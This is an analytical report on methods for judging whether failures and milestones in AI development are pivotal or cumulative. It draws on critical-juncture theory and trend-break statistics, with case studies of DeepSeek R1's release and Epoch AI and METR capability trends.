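# Identifying pivotal and cumulative failures and milestones in AI development

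## What makes an event pivotal or cumulative

A pivotal event in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) is a failure or capability milestone that could easily have gone otherwise, and without which a specified later outcome would have been much less likely, much delayed or very different. A cumulative event contributes to such an outcome along with many others, none of which makes much difference alone. Political scientists, historians and evolutionary biologists have debated this distinction for decades, mostly in studies of revolutions, constitutions and the fossil record, and they developed many of the tools for applying it to AI.

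Whether a failure is pivotal or cumulative affects where effort should go. Suppose a company is about to give an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) control over part of a power grid, and the step will be hard to reverse. If a serious failure depends mainly on that decision, tests and outside review belong in the weeks before it. By contrast, suppose a bank's coding agents introduce 120 flaws a month into its software and its engineers repair 100. The backlog grows by 240 flaws a year, and catching any particular flaw barely changes the chance that the bank's systems fail. Either raising repairs to 125 a month or cutting new flaws to 95 would shrink the backlog. Confusing the two cases could lead a manager to search for one decisive flaw at the bank, or to track monthly averages for the grid while a hard-to-reverse decision goes ahead.

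### The terms

An *event* has a clear beginning and end, so OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 counts as an event but "the rise of chatbots" does not. An *outcome* is the later state of affairs against which someone judges the event's importance, such as the number of weekly chatbot users at the end of 2024. A *counterfactual* is a statement of what would have happened without the event, such as "if OpenAI had held ChatGPT back, another company would have released an equally popular chatbot within a year." This example may be false, but any claim that the release was important depends on some counterfactual.

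A cause is *necessary* for an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. For example, an agent can delete a customer's files only if it has permission to delete them. A cause is *sufficient* if it brings about the outcome by itself, as when cutting the power to the only data centre that runs a chatbot takes the chatbot offline. Most real causes are neither. A customer may permanently lose files because an agent has permission to delete them, the agent misreads an instruction, and nobody has kept a backup. These conditions are sufficient together but not individually, and files can also be lost in other ways. Philosophers call each of these conditions an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. As Dowding points out in *Process Tracing*, a condition can be necessary for an outcome without explaining it: no party can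 win an election unless one is held, but holding the election does not explain why Labor won. Similarly, every AI failure requires electricity, but that does not explain why any of them happened.

An event is *contingent* if what people knew beforehand gave them no strong reason to expect it and it could well have gone otherwise. An example is a well-tested agent failing after a contractor changed one setting the night before. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* (García-Montoya and Mahoney, 2019) measures contingency as the percentage of possible worlds in which the event does not happen, so a failure that was 80% likely has a contingency of 20%. The paper ties this judgement to expectations, which differ between people. A jump in a model's abilities may surprise the public even though its developers forecast it from smaller training runs. Anyone who calls an event contingent therefore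 has to say whose knowledge they mean.

Contingent events can seem impossible to explain because, as *Contingency and explanation* (2017) sets out, explaining an event means showing that it was likely in the circumstances, and a contingent event was not. In practice, an analyst can still trace what followed from such an event, even if the event itself remains partly unexplained.

A process is *path-dependent* when early steps in one direction make further steps in that direction more likely. For example, each library that programmers write for Nvidia's CUDA software makes it harder for them to switch to another firm's chips. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) illustrates the idea with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full.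 If the urn holds *n* balls and a share *p* of them is red, drawing a red ball raises the red share by (1 − *p*)/(*n* + 1). The first draw therefore moves the red share from 50% to either 67% or 33%, while a draw from an evenly split urn of 1,000 balls moves it by about 0.05 percentage points. If the process is repeated many times from any given point, the average final red share equals the share at that point. The first draw therefore shifts the expected final share more than 300 times as much as the later one, although each adds one ball. An event's importance can thus depend almost entirely on its timing rather than its size.

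A *threshold* is the level at which a gradual build-up produces a sudden change. If the volunteers who maintain a program can check 50 AI-written bug reports a day, the threshold is 50, and a backlog forms beyond it. The *trigger* is the last event before the change, here the day's 51st report, which may be no worse than the others. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Capoccia and Kelemen warn against confusing such a tipping point with a moment of real choice. They accept that someone might have delayed the change at the last minute, but argue that when the cause is cumulative, the probability of the outcome rises steadily, and no short period stands out as the one in which a decision could have determined the outcome.

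### Four kinds of event

García-Montoya and Mahoney call an event critical if it was both contingent and an important cause of the outcome in the case at hand. To be a cause, the event must have happened, come before the outcome, and been to some degree necessary or sufficient for it. An event can contribute to sufficiency by starting a chain of events that ends in the outcome, or to necessity by changing the circumstances so that the outcome becomes possible. An important cause is close to being necessary or sufficient, and more than negligibly the other. García-Montoya and Mahoney attach percentages to both conditions. The second condition excludes causes like electricity, which may be necessary for an outcome but is negligibly sufficient for it.

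Their "critical event" is close to what this report calls a pivotal event, but a pivotal event may also be one without which the outcome would have arrived much later or in a very different form.

Events can be contingent or expected, and important or unimportant, which gives four kinds. The table sorts hypothetical events by their bearing on one hypothetical outcome, a 2030 law requiring licences for AI agents.

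| | Important for the law | Unimportant on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent | A fault that no test had found lets an agent shut down a hospital's records for a day, and parliament revives a bill it had dropped. | The minister falls ill for a week, and a deputy presents the bill on schedule. |
| Expected | The party that promised licences wins the election, as every poll had forecast. | An agent issues a wrong refund, one of several hundred small errors that month. |

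The hospital failure is the pivotal event. The minister's illness is noise: surprising, but with no steady effect on the result.

The election is harder to classify. García-Montoya and Mahoney argue that an expected event cannot be an important cause of a surprising outcome, because any important cause of a contingent outcome must itself be contingent. This is right when the cause is nearly sufficient. If the party was 95% certain to win, and a win leads to the law nine times in ten, the law was at least 0.95 × 0.9 ≈ 86% likely, so it was not surprising. The argument is weaker when the cause is nearly necessary but far from sufficient. If the law almost never passes without a win, and a win leads to it only one time in five, its chance was about 19%. The law was then surprising even though the win, one of its important causes, was expected. An analyst would still have to find out why the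 win led to the law in this case.

The wrong refund is neither surprising nor important, and most accounts would rightly leave it out. García-Montoya and Mahoney make one major exception, for gradual explanations, in which the main causes are many small, unexceptional events like this one that push in a consistent direction until they produce an outcome that looks puzzling from a distance. The law would still pass without one refund error, but it might not if none of the small errors of those ten years had happened.

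Small events generally have to push in the same direction to have a large cumulative effect. A thousand one-unit pushes in the same direction add up to 1,000 units, whereas a thousand in random directions typically add up to only about 32, the square root of 1,000. Agent errors build towards a licensing law because nearly every one makes somebody slightly more willing to support it, but ministers' illnesses have no consistent effect that could accumulate. In path-dependent processes, however, early accidents do not cancel out, as Pierson stresses, so it is worth checking whether later events could have reinforced a small surprise before dismissing it as noise.

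### Where the contrast comes from

In political science, the idea of decisive moments goes back at least to Karl Polanyi, who in 1944 divided the rise of the market economy into "critical periods" and the stretches that connect them. In the 1960s, Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan traced the party systems of Western Europe to three crucial junctures in each nation's history. Reviewing this tradition, Capoccia and Kelemen found that most later authors used the term "critical juncture" loosely. Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome than they were before or will be afterwards. Such a period need not end in change, so a company that nearly abandons its safety tests but then keeps them has still been through a critical juncture.

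After the juncture, development becomes path dependent. *Path dependency and contingency* (2012) cites the American Interstate highway programme, which favoured cars over rail in the 1950s and left the United States with a passenger railway that is now very hard to run profitably. Economists had developed the idea for technologies such as the QWERTY keyboard, where the first step may be a string of accidents. Capoccia and Kelemen think this emphasis on accident is misleading in politics because it leaves out power. In much of Europe, for example, people drive on the right because of decrees, not because drivers settled on a side by chance, as they do on the island in a favourite textbook illustration. Paris adopted a keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests carried it abroad. Similarly, a technical standard in AI that seems to have emerged from thousands of developers' habits may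 originate in a decision by one or two large firms.

The opposing school holds that this focus on shocks has hidden most change. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, use the British House of Lords as an example. The young Labour Party wanted to abolish it but never did. Instead, governments of different parties curbed its powers in 1911, added life members in 1958, and later removed most of the hereditary ones. Over the century, the House went from a stronghold of the aristocracy to a notable defender of civil liberties. Streeck and Thelen (2005), in *Beyond continuity*, had already described modern economies as being transformed by small changes that add up. A common form of such change is "layering", in which reformers add new rules without repealing the old ones. Van der Heijden (2011), in *Institutional Layering*, concluded that the concept connects the two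 schools.

Biologists had the same dispute about how new species arise. In *Punctuated Equilibria* (1972), Eldredge and Gould argued against what they called phyletic gradualism, the view that whole populations turn slowly and evenly into new species. On that view, a sudden break in a series of fossils only means that the intermediate forms have not survived. Eldredge and Gould replied that new species arise quickly in small, isolated populations, between long periods of stability, so many of the breaks are real. They also objected that if every gap is treated as missing evidence, no fossil can ever count as evidence against gradualism.

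Biologists can now use measurement to settle their dispute over steady and abrupt change case by case. In *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025) built a statistical model that estimates the two kinds of change separately on each branch of a family tree. For cephalopods, the group that includes squid and octopuses, they estimate that 99% of changes in bodily form occurred when one species split into two. They note that tests on other groups have rejected this punctuated pattern. *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* explains that a gap in the rock can also make steady change look like a leap. A laboratory that publishes one model a year leaves similar gaps, so outsiders may see a yearly leap where its staff saw steady progress. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh has applied the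 contrast to AI by distinguishing decisive from accumulative risks.

### When the two explanations compete

García-Montoya and Mahoney treat pivotal and cumulative explanations as rivals when they address the same outcome in a single case. Anyone who credits a pivotal event must consider whether a gradual process caused the outcome instead, and vice versa. Explanations of different outcomes don't conflict in this way, and much apparent disagreement comes from leaving the outcome vague. The 1911 reform of the House of Lords, for example, came out of a constitutional crisis, and someone asking why the Lords lost their veto over most laws has a good candidate for a pivotal event. But explaining how the chamber came to defend civil liberties requires the whole series of reforms.

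The invented licensing law works the same way. Suppose complaints about agents were mounting so fast that parliament would have passed the law by 2032 even without the hospital failure. The failure then explains why the law passed in 2030, and the complaints explain why it passed at all. A campaigner who credits the hospital failure and a historian who credits the complaints can both be right, provided each says which question they are answering.

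Dowding goes further and argues that many seemingly competing accounts in social science do not conflict, because some explain a particular case and others a general type of case. He sees little point in carefully defining critical junctures or incremental change. He is right that arguing over the label alone is pointless, but two accounts of the same AI accident can support different spending, one on a single release decision and the other on a rate of repair, so it matters which is correct. Dowding offers a useful test for such cases, which is how stable the link between cause and outcome remains when the background changes a little. If the hospital failure led to a law only because an election was a month away, the election's timing is part of the explanation.

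### The order of the steps

An event is pivotal only in relation to a particular outcome over a particular period, so the analyst first names the event, the outcome and the period. The analyst then checks whether and when the relevant trend changed, and estimates what would have happened without the event, including how soon someone else would have produced the same result. It makes sense to put a number on the event's causal weight only after these steps. For a failure, the analyst also asks how close it came to something worse and what it led people to change. The next step is to test for gradual build-up, even when one event looks like a strong candidate, because a trigger is easily mistaken for a cause. Judging events that are still unfolding comes last because it requires all the earlier steps with less evidence.

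## Name the outcome, the event and the time span

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps before it answers. R1 was open-weight, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it on their own computers. An analyst can judge whether the release was a turning point only after specifying the outcome and whose outcome it is, the boundaries of the event, and the date at which to assess the outcome.

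*Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives R1 a single label, a "punctuation event" for AI as a whole. It cites a record one-day loss in Nvidia's market value, DeepSeek's efficient training methods and the boost R1 gave to open-weight models. R1 may have mattered a great deal for one of these and very little for another.

### The outcome, and whose it is

Capoccia and Kelemen insist on first naming a unit of analysis, such as a party, a policy or a political regime, because a moment that is critical for one institution may leave another untouched. A crisis can remake a country's party system without changing its type of regime, and one institution can face a critical moment while the rest of the country is calm. Suppose an AI agent leaks patient records. The hospital might rewrite its rules on access while the agent's developer changes nothing and parliament never discusses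 it. The leak could then be pivotal for the hospital's rules, but not for the developer's or the country's.

Companies can also fare differently after the same news, so "the market's reaction" is too vague an outcome. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, measured the change in share prices from the close on January 24, 2025 to the close on January 27, when investors reacted to R1. Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost 17.0% and the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 1.5%, while Meta gained 1.9% and Alibaba 2.9%.

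An outcome also needs a measure. The spread of open-weight models could be measured by downloads, by the number of new models built on them, or by the amount of text they process. These measures support different conclusions about R1.

### Where the event begins and ends

R1 has a clear release date, but researchers have dated the event differently. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) uses January 20, the day of the release. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of social media posts, uses January 27, when public attention peaked and DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT in Apple's US app store. Either date can be reasonable, but someone who tracked Nvidia's shares only from January 20 to 24 would miss the 17% fall.

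The event's boundaries also determine which releases it includes. Investors were reacting partly to how little DeepSeek had reportedly spent on training. Taboga cites $5.576 million for the base model, V3, and about $294,000 for the reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, that turned it into R1. These figures exclude earlier research, and analysts later questioned DeepSeek's claims. DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024, so about 95% of the reported cost was for a model that was already public. V3 still exists in the counterfactual if the event is R1 alone, but not if the event is everything DeepSeek released that winter.

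A broad event can be pivotal even when none of its parts is. Suppose five laboratories try the same new method for training reasoning models. There is a 50% chance that the method works at all. If it does, each laboratory independently has a 60% chance of releasing a reasoning model within a year. The chance that at least one model appears is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵) ≈ 49%, so there could easily have been none. But if the method works, removing one laboratory lowers the chance only from 99.0% to 97.4%. If an outcome depends on reasoning models existing, their arrival is therefore pivotal to it, though no single laboratory's release is.

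R1 was likewise one of several reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 came before it, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) notes that OpenAI released o3-mini eleven days after R1. The paper describes o3-mini as a response to R1, but OpenAI had announced the model in December 2024, so R1 could have affected little more than its timing or price. The laboratories were not independent, however, because DeepSeek published its methods. If another laboratory could only have built its model by copying them, that model would not have existed without R1. Whether reasoning models also changed the pace of progress is a separate question, and answering it requires a measured trend.

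The broader the event, the harder it is to judge what would have happened without it. Every AI failure depends on the invention of the computer, but nobody can say much about what the past 80 years would have looked like without computers. A sensible upper limit is the largest event that one identifiable decision, or one uncertain technical result, could have prevented.

Capoccia and Kelemen also require a critical juncture to be short relative to the process it sets going. They would accept a decade as a juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome one year later. This is partly because the longer a period lasts, the more likely ordinary constraints are to return and narrow people's choices. The week between R1's release and Nvidia's fall is short enough to be a juncture for an outcome in late 2026, but the whole of 2025 is too long to be one for an outcome in December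 2025. Their proposed criticalness score also includes the ratio between the durations of the juncture and the process.

### Quick and slow causes and outcomes

In *Politics in Time*, Pierson sorts explanations by whether the cause and the outcome are each quick or slow. *Tempo of change* (2008) lists his examples. A tornado is a quick cause with a quick outcome. An earthquake is a quick release of strain that built up slowly. A meteorite strike is quick but has long-lasting effects, and global warming is slow in both cause and outcome.

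Nvidia's loss in January 2025 resembles the tornado, since news that spread within a week lowered its share price in a day. In an AI version of the earthquake, a company's engineers would check AI-written code a little less carefully each month for three years, until an unnoticed fault took the company's service down within an hour.

The controls that the United States imposed on chip exports to China in October 2022 are closer to the meteorite. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that over the next few years, Chinese researchers shifted towards methods that save computing power and Chinese developers became more active in open-source AI projects. They present this as an association rather than proof that the controls caused these changes.

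Like global warming, the fall in AI prices is cumulative. Jin and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Use has grown as prices have fallen. Taboga reports that OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models, handled 0.53 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a week in January 2025 and 58 trillion a week in July 2026.

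The same cause can fall into two categories, depending on the outcome. The 2022 controls cut Chinese companies off from the best chips almost at once, but any effect on open-source development took years. Capoccia and Kelemen note that Pierson recognised this difficulty. When years separate a cause from its final effect, the analyst has to decide whether the outcome is the process the cause started or the state in which that process ended.

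An analyst who finds a slow cause should test for gradual build-up, but slow causes are easy to overlook. *The Study of Policy Development* (Pierson, 2005) shows this with Doug McAdam's history of the American civil rights movement. The famous events are the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools and the Montgomery bus boycott, which began in 1955. McAdam gives more weight to the decline of the cotton economy after 1925, which weakened the movement's opponents and set off migration that strengthened Black churches, colleges and campaign groups. A study of only 1954 and 1955 would have missed almost all of this.

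### The date at which to read the outcome

Pierson also describes Eric Patashnik's work on three American reforms: airline deregulation, the 1986 tax simplification and the 1996 overhaul of farm subsidies. Each drew attention as a surprising victory over powerful interests. Only airline deregulation lasted, though all three would have looked equally decisive when they became law. After nearly twenty years, traces of the simpler tax code were hard to find.

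R1's apparent effect also depends on when it is measured. Taboga estimates that closed models from the four leading US laboratories handled 64% of OpenRouter's traffic in the week of R1's release. A year later their share was 62%, which suggests that R1 had little effect. By July 2026 it was 23%, but many other companies had released strong open-weight models by then, so the drop doesn't show that R1 transformed the market. Measuring later gives slow effects time to appear, but it also gives other causes more time to affect the result.

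The reading date matters most when an event brings an outcome forward without being needed for it. Suppose a developer releases a model four months before a rival would have released an equally good one. The outcome depends on the first release during those four months, but afterwards it may be much the same either way. The four months are the *replacement lag*, the time until someone else would have produced the same result.

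When a total is growing fast, an event that brings the growth forward by a few months can seem to have a very large effect. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked downloads of open-weight models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Total downloads of Chinese models rose from 97 million in March 2025 to 1.15 billion in March 2026, an increase of 11.9 times. Suppose that growth was steady and that R1 made the total reach every level three months earlier than it otherwise would have. Without R1, the total in March 2026 would have been 1.15 billion ÷ 11.9^0.25 ≈ 620 million. R1 would then have been responsible for about 46% of the downloads up to that date, even though its absence would have delayed them by only three months. That delay could matter a great deal to a company that had to choose a model that spring, but it hardly matters to someone asking whether Chinese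 models would ever take the lead.

### DeepSeek's R1 judged for four outcomes

The table judges the same release four times.

| Outcome | Read at | Figures | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's share price | January 27, 2025 | Down 17.0%, or $589 billion | Probably pivotal |
| The best performance of any AI model | January 2025 | R1 roughly level with o1 in mathematics and science | Not pivotal |
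| US controls on chip exports to China | End of 2024 | New controls in 2022, 2023 and 2024, all before R1 | Not a cause |
| Spread of Chinese open-weight models | Late 2026, from figures for March to August | 1.15 billion downloads, against 723 million for US models | One contributor, which probably brought the spread forward |

The Edge Singapore reported that Nvidia's loss was the largest by any company in one day on the US stock market, and more than twice the previous record of $279 billion. Taboga warns against treating the fall as an estimate of R1's effect, because companies were also publishing their earnings at the time. R1 is still the most likely main cause, because it gave investors a specific reason to worry that laboratories might need fewer chips than expected, and the losses fell mainly on companies that supply computing power. This judgement applies only to the share price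 that week. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, so R1 did not cause demand for Nvidia's chips to collapse.

R1 did little to raise the best available performance because o1 had already reached about the same level. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) lists 21 open-weight models that ranked above the original R1 by December 2025 on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on competing answers. R1 has a much better claim to being pivotal for a separate outcome, the price of that performance. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much.

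R1 cannot have caused export controls that came before it. If anything, the controls shaped R1, since DeepSeek relied on H800s, which Nvidia had developed for China to comply with earlier US rules. The US government later required licences for another such chip, the H20. Jin and colleagues do not attribute that decision to R1, and doing so would require evidence of what officials were considering when they made it.

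The spread of Chinese open-weight models is the hardest of the four to judge. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) argues that R1 was a turning point because it gave other developers reusable methods, had a licence that let companies adopt it freely, and convinced Chinese companies that they could compete. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent increased theirs eight- or ninefold.

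Other evidence suggests that the rise began earlier and mostly involved another company's models. Lambert and Brand trace it to Alibaba's release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, and find that the best Chinese open-weight model overtook the best American one that December, when DeepSeek released V3. By March 2026, the Qwen family had 942 million downloads, about 82% of the total for Chinese models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* counts more than 113,000 models built on Qwen by mid-2025 and about 6,000 built on DeepSeek's models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that, among research papers that used a single family of models, Chinese models made up 60.5% of open-weight use, and Qwen alone nearly half.

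DeepSeek looks far more important when measured by use than by downloads. V3 and R1 handled up to 75.6% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter in June 2025, according to Lambert and Brand. Most downloads are of small models, where Qwen leads, while DeepSeek makes a few very large models that people use heavily. Neither measure captures R1's influence on other companies' decisions to publish their models, which may have been its main effect. So R1 probably sped up a rise that was already under way, but these figures cannot show by how much.

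A narrower outcome, such as Baidu's open release of its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025, would be easier to judge. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, and Meinhardt and colleagues connect the company's reversal to competitive pressure from successful open models. These included R1 and Qwen, so an analyst could look for evidence of which one led Baidu to change its position.

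### A form to fill in first

An analyst who writes down the question before looking at the evidence cannot quietly change it later to suit the answer. The alternative to the actual event needs particular care, because different alternatives raise different questions. For example, DeepSeek might never have built R1, might have sold access to it without publishing the weights, or might have published them six months later. The form below uses the Baidu case as an example.

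| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | One occurrence, and what it includes | DeepSeek publishes R1's weights and methods; V3 is not included |
| Dates | When the event begins and ends | January 20 to 27, 2025 |
| Outcome | One measurable state of affairs, and whose it is | Baidu has released the weights of a flagship model |
| Alternative | What happens in place of the event | DeepSeek sells access to R1 but publishes neither its weights nor its methods |
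| Reading date | The day on which to check the outcome | December 31, 2025 |

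## Check whether the trend changed, and when

With the question fixed, the analyst can look for a break in the measured outcome around the date of the event. Breaks take two forms. In a jump in level, the series moves up at once and then continues at its old pace. In a change of slope, the pace itself changes. If a series follows *y* = *a* + *bt* before some date *T*, both kinds of break fit into one formula for the period after it:

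*y* = *a* + *bt* + *c* + *d*(*t* − *T*)

Here *c* is the jump and *d* is the change in pace. Suppose scores on a test have been rising by 10 points a year. A release that adds 5 points at once without changing the pace puts the series six months ahead of its old path, and the lead stays at six months. A release that raises the pace to 15 points a year has no visible effect on its first day, but the series then gains 5 points on its old path every year. After five years it is 25 points ahead, which would have taken another two and a half years at the old pace.

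### Counting a jump in years

Five points may be a lot on one test and very little on another, so jumps need a common unit. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of sudden advances in technology, measures them in years. It divides the gain by the earlier pace, then subtracts the time that actually passed:

jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly pace − years since the last value

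In AI Impacts' example, a series stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later, a new device reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of earlier progress, and 5 years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. Because the elapsed years are subtracted, a series that stalls for a century and then catches up to its old trend counts as having no jump.

The same calculation works for AI. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. The best score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or 3.0 points a year. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, and o1-mini scored 136.6. At the earlier pace, that gain would have taken 2.2 years. It took twelve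 weeks, so the jump was worth about two years of progress. However, the size of the jump depends heavily on which period the analyst treats as the trend. Epoch AI has also fitted a line to a longer series that starts in 2021, which puts the earlier pace at 8.3 points a year and reduces the jump to about seven months.

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps of at least ten years, produced by 63 events. In many cases the earlier data were so sparse or erratic that a surprising result meant little, so it also judged whether each jump clearly departed from a well-established trend. Ten events produced jumps of more than a century that clearly did.

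These figures are not a base rate, because AI Impacts deliberately studied technologies that seemed likely to have advanced suddenly. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers collected about ninety suggestions and chose promising ones. They found a clear jump of over a century's progress in 32% of their trends, which is at best an upper limit for technology in general. The two AI trends, the strength of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012, had no jump of even ten years. For the image-recognition contest, only two years of earlier results were available for comparison.

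Whether a trend shows a jump also depends on what is measured. Nuclear weapons brought about 7,000 years' worth of progress in energy released per weight of explosive, but no clear progress in energy per dollar. Jumps appeared in 13 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in only 2 of the 6 that more closely tracked what the product was for, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day.

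Some events changed a trend's slope, with or without a jump in its level. A superconductor discovered in 1987 raised the record temperature for superconductivity by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate, and the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. The number of books produced in Western Europe had been doubling every 104 years, and after the printing press it doubled every 43. Land speed records show no jump equal to ten years of progress when treated as one straight trend, but shortly after the first jet-propelled car they began rising by 164 miles per hour a year instead of 1.8.

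An important event can also leave no break in the trend. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in progress against American syphilis deaths when penicillin arrived. Deaths might have stopped falling without it, but we can't tell from the trend alone. Steady gains in AI training efficiency could similarly come from a few large inventions or many small ones.

### One line or two

To find a break whose date is unknown, an analyst can fit one straight line to the series, then fit two lines that meet at a bend, and compare the results. Epoch AI did this with the 17 models that set a new record on its index between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 dates for the bend, and April 8, 2024 left the smallest squared errors. The index rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

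A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because it can follow more of the random scatter. Statisticians therefore add a penalty for each extra parameter. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 points per parameter, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds the natural logarithm of the number of data points, which for 17 models is about 2.8. Lower totals are better. The bent line has two extra parameters, the date of the bend and the second slope. On Epoch AI's figures, it fitted better by about 9 points before the penalty, and its total was still lower by 5.2 points on AIC and 3.4 on BIC. Epoch AI calculates that the BIC result gives odds of 5.7 to 1 in favour of a bend, for someone who thought both shapes equally likely beforehand. Those odds are probably somewhat generous, since the penalty counts a search through 5,000 dates as one ordinary parameter.

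Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples from its data, with some models appearing twice and others not at all. The bent line had the better AIC score in 90% of the samples and the better BIC score in about 80%. The size of the speed-up was much less certain, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

As Epoch AI acknowledged, this comparison is limited because two lines would fit better than one even if progress had been accelerating smoothly all along. A better test compares more types of curve by how well they predict data they weren't fitted to. The analyst fits each curve to the early part of the series, predicts the later part, records the errors, then adds the next AI model to the early part and repeats. A curve that only fit the noise in the early data will predict the later data badly.

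### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) reports such a test on four measures. The first is the capabilities index. The second is the 50% time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model would succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds of completing a task that takes an expert two hours, however quickly the model works. Epoch AI used the logarithm of the horizon, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. The third measure combines several mathematics benchmarks, and the fourth comes from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write programs for unusual machine-learning problems.

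Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | *a* + *bt* | The pace never changes |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump, a new pace or both |
| Bent line | One line, or two that meet, whichever has the lower BIC | At most one change of pace |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | The pace rises, but ever more slowly |
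| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | The pace rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | The pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | The pace rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | The pace grows without limit as a fixed date approaches |

The main score was the average error in predicting all models released in the six months after the data ended. Epoch AI chose six months in advance as a compromise between making a real forecast and working with the short history available. It then checked whether leaving out single models or blocks of days would change the winner.

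Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, the time horizon and mathematics. Across these three, separating reasoning models from other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. One form of hindsight also remains, because the researchers knew that reasoning models had arrived when they chose to include that split among the candidates.

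A single straight line best predicted results on WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that the format may be the reason, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and laboratories have not focused their recent training on such conditions. But WeirdML had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real break could have gone undetected.

The three accelerating measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning because software can check answers automatically, and laboratories have worked hard on them. The study is therefore good evidence of a break in these fields but much weaker evidence of one in, say, legal advice. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports a new round of METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's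 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models lagged on tasks that need judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

### Why the date does not settle the cause

The choice of measure affects whether reasoning models, the obvious candidate, arrived early enough to have caused the 2024 break. Epoch AI dated the break in its index to five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, and the 90% interval for that date, March 17, 2023 to August 19, 2024, also ended before the release. The same method applied to METR's time horizon dated the break to October 2024, a month after the release, and found a speed-up of 40%.

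Another analyst refitted METR's series thousands of times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The median date for the bend was late April 2024. Half of the dates fell between late February and early May, and only 5% fell after about May 11. Epoch AI's date for the same measure is roughly half a year later. Leaving out models tests how much the date depends on individual models, not whether a bend is the right shape for the trend.

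Fitting two lines that meet at a bend is wrong if the series also jumped. Both analyses required the lines to meet, and such lines can reproduce a jump only by turning upwards before it happens. The trend lines that Epoch AI published from data of September 2026 show how large this error can be. The line for non-reasoning models rises by about 6 points a year and stands at 132.6 on the day of o1-preview's release. The line for reasoning models rises by about 14 points a year and stands at 137.3 that day. The gap of 4.7 points shrinks by 7.8 points for each year back in time, so the lines cross 0.6 years earlier, in early February 2024. The fitted bend can therefore fall in the spring of 2024 even if its cause arrived that September.

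Reasoning models therefore remain a possible cause, but the same data suggest that they were not the only one. The best score among non-reasoning models rose by 1.4 points in the thirteen months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. It then rose by 10 points in less than eleven months, with GPT-4.5 in February 2025. These models do not work through long chains of intermediate steps, so something else must have improved them.

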